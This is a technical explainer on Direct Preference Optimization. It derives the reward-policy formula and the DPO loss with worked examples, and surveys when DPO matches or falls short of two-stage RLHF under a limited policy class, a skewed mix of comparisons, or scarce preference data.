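# Direct Preference Optimization: when its formula linking policy and reward holds, and when it fails

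## The decision problem and the preference data

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a model, usually a language model, on records of which of two outputs people preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to replace a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a second model that predicts people's preferences, then train the language model to score well on it. DPO does both jobs with a single loss function, the quantity that training reduces. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, all of which call for one response to one prompt.

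DPO's saving depends on a formula that connects a reward with the policy that is optimal for it. If the formula holds, DPO aims at the same policy as the longer procedure. Otherwise, training still produces a model, but it may be the wrong one, and the loss won't show it.

### A prompt, two responses and a vote

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a single record. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests apologising, explaining briefly and naming a new deadline. The other suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. A rater prefers the first. The record contains the prompt x, the winning response y_w and the losing response y_l, but no score, reason or measure of how strongly the rater felt.

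Labelers are asked to compare responses rather than score them partly because people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, while tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Comparisons are also cheap to collect in bulk. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

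A *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the state can be the prompt x and the action the whole response y, so π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and π(y | x) is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training starts from the *reference policy*, π_ref, and penalizes moving away from it. The reference policy is usually a model already trained to imitate good answers.

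The *reward*, r(x, y), is a number for how good response y is as an answer to x. Nobody observes the reward, but RLHF and DPO both assume that the votes depend on it, and both try to train a policy that produces high-reward responses.

### The objective

RLHF and DPO share one objective: high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

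The expectation E runs over prompts from the dataset and responses that π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

and the objective averages this over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref made rare. The positive number β sets the price of each unit.

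To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.37 | 1.43 | −0.04 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.31 | −1.47 |

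At β = 1, a large move towards the better response raises the objective, but moving all the probability to it does not. At β = 5, keeping the reference policy gives a higher objective than either move in the table.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using the penalty. It preserves variety in the output, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward estimate is reliable. In their style tasks, the raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. But a heavy penalty can make the best policy unreachable when that policy looks very different from the reference, as Zhang and Ying (2024) point out in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*.

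β fixes the price of distance, not the distance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a target.

DPO also needs the penalty to work backwards from the policy to the reward. With the penalty, the optimal probabilities depend on the size of the reward differences. Without it, an optimal policy can put all its probability on the best response, whether that response is slightly better or much better than the others, and we could then learn from the policy only which response is best.

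### From votes to rewards

Something has to connect an unseen reward with a vote. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. It makes the probability of a vote a function of the reward difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. If the first response has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 1, the difference is 2, and the probability that a rater picks the first is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.881. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.982. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this with the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

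Rewards of 103 and 101 would give the same vote probability, 0.881. Adding any constant to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt leaves every vote probability unchanged, so votes can determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. DPO depends on this ambiguity.

The logistic curve can be derived from a simple model of how a rater votes. The rater perceives each response's reward plus some random noise, and votes for the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve common in the study of extremes), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, as Zeng and colleagues explain. Other noise gives another *link function*, which is a function that turns a reward difference into the probability of a vote.

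Raters disagree often enough for the exact shape of the Bradley-Terry curve to matter. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. As a rough estimate, if every pair had the same reward difference and raters voted independently, a difference of 2 would produce 79% agreement under the Bradley-Terry model, and 73% would correspond to a difference of about 1.6. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer. This limits the predicted probability to at most 0.95, whereas in the plain model it can approach 1.

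### The two-stage method

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Fitting a reward to human preferences and then optimising it was an older idea, but they scaled it up to deep neural networks, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to pretrained language models, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT.

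**Stage one fits a reward model.** This is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. For each recorded pair, training lowers the loss

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

which is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the vote the rater actually cast. If the network puts the winner 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the loser 2 points ahead, the loss is 2.13. Averaged over the dataset, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, the same calculation as in logistic regression.

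**Stage two optimises the policy by reinforcement learning.** The language model generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. From this score, the training program subtracts β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), whose average over the policy's own responses is exactly the KL penalty. An algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), then shifts probability towards responses that scored well. Because stage two optimises the reward estimated in stage one rather than the true reward, a policy that moves far from the reference can produce responses whose rewards are poorly estimated.

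The method worked well enough that raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But it is laborious, because developers have to train several networks and generate text throughout the second stage. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO adds one more network, a critic that estimates expected reward.

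DPO keeps the loss from stage one but writes the reward in it as β times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. Fitting the votes then trains the policy directly, so stage two is unnecessary. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) points out that DPO still uses the same kind of data and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so any fault in that assumption carries over. DPO also adds a risk because, unlike reinforcement learning, it can't train a policy without a formula linking policy and reward. Whether that formula holds depends on the kind of decision problem.

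### One choice or many

A *bandit* is a decision problem with one choice and no later states. The name comes from slot machines, and each option is called an "arm". Ouyang and colleagues describe their training environment as a bandit that presents a prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and then ends.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a decision problem with a sequence of states, actions and transitions. It starts in a state s₁, such as a prompt. At each step h the policy picks an action a_h with probability π(a_h | s_h), and the next state s_{h+1} follows from a transition rule P(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h). One full run of states and actions is a *trajectory*. As before, the objective is expected reward minus a KL penalty, but it now uses the total reward over the trajectory and β times the sum of the KL divergences at its states.

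Transitions are *deterministic* if the state and action fix the next state, and *random* if they fix only its probabilities. Three cases from language models show the difference.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is the old text with that token appended, so transitions are deterministic. The model samples its tokens at random, but that randomness belongs to the policy.

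Running fixed code is deterministic too, though less obviously. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models that write a program partway through a maths problem, read its output and carry on. The code written so far determines that output, even though the model does not write the output itself. This is no longer true if the program draws fresh random numbers or reads a web page that changes.

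In a conversation, the next state is random because it includes the user's reply to the model's message. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) treats that reply as a sample from the environment. For example, a policy acting as a tutor chooses its question but doesn't control the reply, which may be a correct answer from one pupil and a shrug from another.

### What a user of DPO has to find out

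1. **Is it one choice or many?** Text that a model writes without interruption can count as either. The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one arm, while standard RLHF systems optimise it token by token. Once a program or a person contributes something between the model's actions, the single-choice reading no longer fits, because the policy does not choose the whole trajectory.

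2. **Are the transitions random?** Zhang and Ying restrict the formula behind DPO to bandits and to MDPs with deterministic transitions. Xiong and colleagues reach the same limit from the other side: their multi-turn version of the loss is valid for code execution, and biased when the messages come from a human or another language model.

3. **What did the raters judge?** Christiano and colleagues showed raters short clips and assumed that votes followed the reward summed over each clip. Other datasets hold votes on complete conversations, or on single turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* warns that a rater can hardly say which of two turns is better without seeing how the user reacts. But a rater who does see the reaction may be voting partly on luck.

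4. **Does any reward explain the votes?** A reward puts the responses to a prompt in a single order. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward fits, with the logistic link or any other increasing one. And even when a reward does exist, winning votes and earning reward are different goals. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) points out that the policy with the best guaranteed win rate under Bradley-Terry votes need not be the policy with the highest expected reward. The logistic curve flattens out, so a huge reward difference wins hardly more votes than a large one.

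## Deriving the loss when each response is a single choice

The formula behind DPO is easiest to derive if we treat the problem as a bandit in which the whole response is a single choice. We first find the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, then solve for the reward in terms of that policy, and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry model.

### The optimal policy for a known reward

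The objective averages over prompts, and the policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt, so we can solve the problem one prompt at a time. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ].

Rafailov and colleagues rearrange this into a KL divergence. Taking −β outside the sum leaves −r/β inside it, and r/β is the same as log exp(r/β). The two logarithms then combine:

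J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ] ).

The sum now looks like the divergence between π and the quantity in square brackets, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. But the reweighted values don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing by their total, Z(x), fixes that:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

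π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimal policy, and its objective value is β · log Z(x). The expression for π* is the *reward-policy formula*.

The divergence in the last line measures distance from the optimal policy, not from the reference policy as the original penalty does.

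The argument assumes that the policy can give the responses any probabilities that add up to 1. A real network can't produce every such set of probabilities, so this assumption is one of the things to check before using DPO.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

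| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fifth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323, so its objective is 1.027, which equals log Z, as derived. The objective is 0.700 for the reference policy and 0.391 for a policy that always answers with C.

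B loses a little probability even though its reward is positive. A response gains probability only if its reward is above β · log Z, which is 1.027 here and depends on all the responses.

Raising β from 0.5 to 5 lowers the optimal policy's probability of choosing C from 0.80 to 0.26.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms in the reward-policy formula and solving for the reward gives

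r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

In the example, each log-ratio is the reward minus 1.027, so the two policies determine the rewards 0, 1 and 2 up to a constant shared by all three.

That constant is the obstacle to using the formula directly. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain β · log Z(x), so it cancels:

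P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( β · log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β · log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

For C against A, the difference is 0.973 − (−1.027) = 2, and σ(2) = 0.881. The original rewards give the same probability.

### The loss

The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the policy in training, π_θ, in its place, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training then looks for the θ that makes the recorded votes most probable. For a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the loss is

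−log σ( β · log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ),

averaged over the dataset. This is the reward model's loss from the two-stage method, with the *implicit reward*, β times the log-ratio, where the reward model's output used to be. For data that rank several responses at once, Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, and Z(x) cancels there too.

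The example shows how training can find the right policy without calculating Z. Suppose a very large number of raters vote, and C beats A 88.1% of the time while B beats A 73.1% of the time. The loss is lowest when C's log-ratio is 2 above A's and B's is 1 above A's. Many sets of numbers meet those two conditions, but only one of them adds up to 1, and it is the optimal policy in the table. A language model's probabilities always add up to 1, which fixes the missing constant.

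Even the optimal policy doesn't bring the loss to zero if raters disagree. On pairs where one response wins 88.1% of the votes, the lowest possible average loss is 0.365.

The calculation needs only four log-probabilities per pair, one for each response under each policy, and training doesn't generate any text. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute its two log-probabilities once and store them. Nathan Lambert estimates in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that this cuts peak memory use by about half.

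### Rewards that differ by a function of the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt x. This is the added constant that we can't infer from votes.

Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both the reweighted probabilities and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the factor cancels in the division. With rewards of 10, 11 and 12 in place of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal probabilities in the example are still 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The optimal policy is therefore unaffected by f(x), the part of the reward that can't be inferred from the votes.

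Implicit rewards can only rank answers to the same prompt, because the true reward also includes β · log Z(x), which varies by prompt and which DPO never estimates. If an answer to a medical question has an implicit reward of 0.9 and a poem has one of 0.4, we can't conclude that the medical answer has the higher true reward.

Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper shows that every reward function is equivalent to one written as a log-ratio, the implicit reward of some policy, provided that β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability, however small. The proof subtracts β · log Z(x) from the reward. This amount depends only on the prompt, so the result is an equivalent reward. By the inverted formula, that reward is exactly β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy.

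Rafailov and colleagues also prove that there is only one such policy. If two policies had equivalent implicit rewards, one policy's probabilities would be the other's multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the factor must be 1 and the policies are the same. The policy in the example's table corresponds to the rewards −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, the only member of the family for which Z is 1.

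So DPO can express any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can. This means that the right policy exists as a function, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network can represent that policy or that a finite set of votes will identify it.

The optimal policy doesn't depend on log Z(x), but Rafailov and colleagues argue that leaving it out can make reinforcement learning updates very noisy. Some earlier systems estimated it with a second network, and others subtracted the reward of a human-written answer. DPO does neither, because log Z(x) cancels when it compares the two responses in a pair.

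### What each training step does

Training changes θ in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. Write r̂(x, y) for the implicit reward. For one pair, the gradient is

−β · σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ].

The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the winner and away from the loser. The factor σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) scales the update. It equals the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rater would prefer the loser. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order therefore get the most weight. For example, the factor is 0.881 when the loser's implicit reward is 2 higher than the winner's, and 0.119 when it is 2 lower.

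(In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues print the two implicit rewards in the opposite order, which would give the most weight to pairs that are already right. The formula in their main text is correct.)

The weights also explain why training stops at the right gap when raters disagree. Suppose C is 2 ahead of A, and 88.1% of votes favour C. Each of those votes widens the gap with weight 0.119, while each of the other 11.9% narrows it with weight 0.881. The total push is the same in both directions (0.881 × 0.119), so the gap stays at 2.

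Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with *unlikelihood* training, which raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's without this weight. Training can then keep lowering the loser's log-probability indefinitely, because log-probabilities have no lower bound. On summarisation, the resulting model produced text such as the word "when" repeated dozens of times.

The weight doesn't ensure that the winner's own probability rises. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both probabilities fall, as long as the loser's falls by a larger factor. In the three-response example, suppose the only votes are for B over A. If training moves B from 0.3 to 0.2 and A from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.262, while the probability of C, which nobody voted on, rises from 0.2 to 0.7. Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model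 in which the gap also widened while the winners' log-probability fell.

β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and it also converts log-ratios into reward differences. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At that setting, an implicit reward difference of 2 requires a log-ratio difference of 20, so the odds of the winner against the loser must grow to about 485 million times their value under the reference policy. In long texts, the change per token is small. Spread over 100 tokens, it is 0.2 in log-probability per token.

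Standard DPO does not control the policy's distance from the reference model during training, whereas Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β in some runs to hold a target divergence. Lambert points out that the dataset and the chosen β determine where the policy should end up. A developer who wants a different distance has to train again with a different β.

The policy begins as a copy of the reference, so every log-ratio is zero, every weight is 0.5 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. An average loss well above that during training means the policy predicts the votes worse than it did at the start. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, recorded a loss of 4.95 at step 500 and 33.7 at step 4,500 while training a 7-billion-parameter model. They suggested learning-rate, data or hardware problems as possible causes. The loss later fell as low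 as 0.015, but this low loss on the training pairs was not evidence of better answers. The trained model's answers scored lower than the original model's on ROUGE, which measures the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer.

### Where the formula came from

The reward-policy formula is older than DPO and large language models. A version of it appeared in 2006 in control theory, the study of how to steer a system at the lowest cost. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* considers a system that moves between states at random when left alone. A controller can change the probabilities of the next state, but doing so adds a cost equal to the KL divergence from the system's natural behaviour. The best probabilities are the natural ones multiplied by exp(−v) and normalised, where v is the expected future cost from the next state. With costs in place of rewards,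 this has the same form as the formula above. But Todorov's controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly, which most policies can't do.

Peters and Schaal's robotics paper, *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, is the earliest work that Rafailov and colleagues credit for the formula. It covers problems with an immediate reward, the same setting as the bandit here. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derived a version that limits the KL divergence instead of penalizing it with a fixed coefficient, and used it to train simulated robots. Their method imitates recorded actions, weighting each by exp(advantage/β), where the advantage is how much better the action did than average for its state. Some weights became so large that Peng and colleagues had to cap them.

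*Sequence Tutor* (2016) brought the KL penalty to models that generate sequences. The penalty keeps a new policy close to a model already trained on data while the policy learns to earn reward, much as RLHF keeps its policy close to a reference policy.

These methods all start with a reward and look for a policy. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) works in the other direction, inferring an expert's costs from the expert's behaviour. In an ordinary decision problem, many different costs could explain the same behaviour. With the KL cost, the behaviour determines the costs, so the method can fit a value function to observed moves by maximum likelihood and then calculate the costs from it. This avoids solving the control problem, just as DPO avoids reinforcement learning. But the method needs examples of optimal behaviour, while DPO uses votes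 on behaviour that may be far from optimal.

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derived the optimal policy for a bandit with a reference policy. They then wrote the estimated reward as a constant plus the penalty strength times the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy, which is the equation DPO uses. They fitted it to observed rewards by least squares, so they also had to estimate the constant. DPO's new step was to put the equation into a model of pairwise votes, which removes the constant and the need to observe any reward.

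*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is a prior belief about what text to produce, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy, which is the target of training, is the updated belief. This can fail in two separate ways. The target may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or training may not reach the target. DPO changes how we try to reach the target, but even perfect training would not remove a flaw in the reward implied by the votes. The formula is still in use, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for complete trajectories.

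### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. They gave the language model GPT-2-large the first few tokens of IMDb film reviews and trained it to continue them positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. For each of 25,000 openings, they generated four continuations and used the classifier to form six pairs.

The experiment included 22 training runs with several methods, mostly varying how far the policy could move. DPO earned the highest reward at every KL divergence measured, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's reward directly.

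That last result also shows that PPO fell short of the optimum in these runs. PPO with the true reward is designed to find the policies with the highest possible reward at a given divergence, yet it scored lower than DPO. The experiment also had no noise in its preferences, because the classifier always chose the continuation with the higher score, whereas Bradley-Terry raters sometimes choose the worse one. It therefore showed that DPO achieves a high reward for a given divergence, but not that it recovers a reward from noisy votes.

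The second test used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries, and a set of human votes on summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Each model was run at its best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. DPO's results also varied less with temperature. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

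A gap of four points is small for this kind of test, because changing the judge's instructions can shift the result by more than that. When Rafailov and colleagues compared the two methods directly, human raters preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the instructions asked for a concise summary, and 47% when they didn't. The 61% and 57% came from the instructions that asked for concision, under which GPT-4's judgments agreed better with people's overall.

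The comparison with RLHF on single-turn dialogue was indirect. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature that made it better than the base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they generated 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better, with much less computation per answer.

### DPO in 2025 and 2026

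DPO took some months to catch on. According to Lambert, researchers needed until about autumn 2023 to find suitable data and settings, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular. It is now usually one stage among several:

- The developers of SmolLM 3 (July 2025) and Olmo 3 (November 2025) applied DPO to written-out reasoning, after training the models to imitate good examples.
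- Liquid AI used a version that adjusts for response length in LFM2 (November 2025), followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.
- Nvidia combined DPO with a second loss in Nemotron 3 (December 2025), using data that a reward model had scored.

Lambert thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. It is simple and stable, but it trains on a fixed dataset that covers only some of the responses a model might give, which slightly lowers its peak performance. Most large laboratories have the resources for more complicated methods with better peak results. He also thinks the choice among DPO and its many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

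The data used for DPO have changed more than the loss. Most preference labels now come from a strong language model rather than from people. In a recipe that Lambert says Olmo 3 used, the chosen response can come from a large model (e.g. 32 billion parameters) and the rejected response from a much smaller one (e.g. 0.6 billion). The recipe treats the larger model's response as the winner without comparing the two. The loss is the same, but there is no rater whose reward it could recover, so the derivation above doesn't explain why such training works. The evidence for it is how well the resulting models perform.

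## Checking the policy class and the data

DPO can miss the optimal policy even if each response is a single choice and the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. It also needs a network that can represent that policy, a reference policy that gives every relevant response some probability, and comparisons that cover those responses. The two-stage method has weaknesses too, which sometimes make DPO the better choice.

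### When the network can't represent the optimal policy

A network's *policy class* is the set of all policies it can produce as its weights vary. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so training can't set each response's probability separately.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give a small example of a policy class that doesn't contain the optimal policy. Responses A and B each have a reward of 12, and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform and β is 1. In this policy class, C's log-ratio is always halfway between A's and B's, and A's and B's can differ by at most 4. The optimal policy would divide nearly all its probability between A and B, but no policy in the class can make both more likely than C.

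DPO returns the reference policy. Votes between A and B split evenly, which favours equal log-ratios for the two. Votes for A over C raise A's probability and lower B's, and votes for B over C do the reverse by the same amount, so the effects cancel.

The two-stage method optimises the objective itself within the class, so it can do better by assigning B very little probability. Probabilities of 0.867 for A, 0.016 for B and 0.117 for C give an objective of 9.93, compared with 8.00 for the reference policy.

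DPO does better if we restrict the reward model instead of the policy. A reward model that must put C's reward halfway between A's and B's fits the votes best when it gives all three the same reward. Moving away from the reference policy in stage two then brings no gain, so the objective stays at 8.00. DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches the true optimum, 11.59.

Shi and colleagues prove the general pattern for unlimited votes and perfect optimisation:

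| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy class lacks the optimum | The two-stage method does at least as well | Either can win |

In the last case, the two methods return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward differences.

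Their experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) fit the table. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, the two-stage method beat a version of DPO that generates new pairs during training. When they instead trained only the reward model's last block and output layer, DPO did better.

It is hard to tell in advance which case a real project falls into. Reward models are often much smaller than policies, which favours DPO. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy must learn the harder function, because each token's probability has to reflect the value of everything that might follow. They also attribute DPO's win in the 2023 sentiment experiment to a weak reward model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also beat the version of PPO that received the true reward.

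Even when a network is large enough, training can restrict which policies it learns. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO and the two-stage method can give different results once developers stop training early or penalise large weights. In a test with three responses, the two methods agreed without this penalty. Adding the same penalty to both made their results differ, and a stronger penalty increased the difference.

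### When the mix of comparisons changes the answer

With enough votes on every pair, comparing one pair ten times as often as another affects DPO's result only if the policy class doesn't contain the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the policy in the class whose predicted vote probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. When no policy in the class fits every pair, the most frequently compared pairs have the most influence on the result.

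In their example, C's log-ratio must also be halfway between A's and B's, but the rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. The table shows the calculation for β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

| Method and comparisons | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, A against C only | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, A against B only | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 2.20 |
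| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 2.17 |
| Two-stage method with the true reward | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 2.42 |

Raters correctly prefer A to C, but this policy class can raise A above C only by pushing B, the best response, below it. The trained policy then earns less reward than the starting policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that this happens even with unlimited votes and perfect optimisation, as long as raters compare A with C often enough.

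Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward during training. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy class can't express, and a penalty limits how much they absorb of the part that should change the policy. In the example, the rewards (2, 3, 1) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the class can express, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which gives A and B the same reward. The policy learns only the first part, so it favours B whatever the mix of comparisons, provided that they link all three responses. AuxDPO matches the two-stage method closely only when β is large. At β = 1, it would give B a probability of 0.506, compared with 0.664 for the two-stage method.

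Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. AuxDPO's gain over DPO is large, but the comparison didn't include a two-stage model, so we can't tell how much of DPO's shortfall came from the restricted policy class.

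### When votes are scarce

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare how much expected reward each method loses when it has only n votes. They assume a reward that is linear in d_R features and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. Both classes contain what they need. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the losses due to limited data are

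two-stage method: √(d_R / n)  DPO: d_P / (β · n)

Both methods also lose some reward to the KL penalty, and this loss grows with β. The two-stage method can avoid it by making β very small, but DPO can't, because the other term in its loss grows as β shrinks. The best compromise for DPO is a β proportional to √(d_P / n), which brings its loss to √(d_P / n). As the number of votes n grows, both methods then improve at the same rate, but DPO's loss depends on the number of features in the policy rather than in the reward. If the policy has 100 times as many features as the reward, DPO needs about 100 times as many votes for the same guarantee.

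If the true reward isn't linear, the two-stage bound includes an extra error that more votes can't remove. DPO can shrink its own extra error by lowering β as the dataset grows, provided that its policy class still contains the optimal policy.

A neural network has no obvious d_R or d_P, so a developer can't use these bounds to decide how many votes to collect. But they suggest that scarce data harms DPO more when the reward is simpler than the policy. Shi and colleagues prove a case of this for two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. The reward model's squared error then scales with k · log d / n and DPO's with d / n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, the proof relies on a method that searches for small sets of features, which takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee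 for a method that takes less is weaker.

Shi and colleagues also trained reward models and DPO policies from the same starting network on 1,000 to 9,000 votes about safety and quality. The reward models learned the preferences from fewer votes than DPO's implicit reward did.

### Responses that nobody compared

The reference policy limits what either method can find. The optimal policy only reweights the reference probabilities, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under the optimal one. Language models rarely assign a response exactly zero probability, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect. With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 2, a response that starts at 10^−15 still ends below one in a million.

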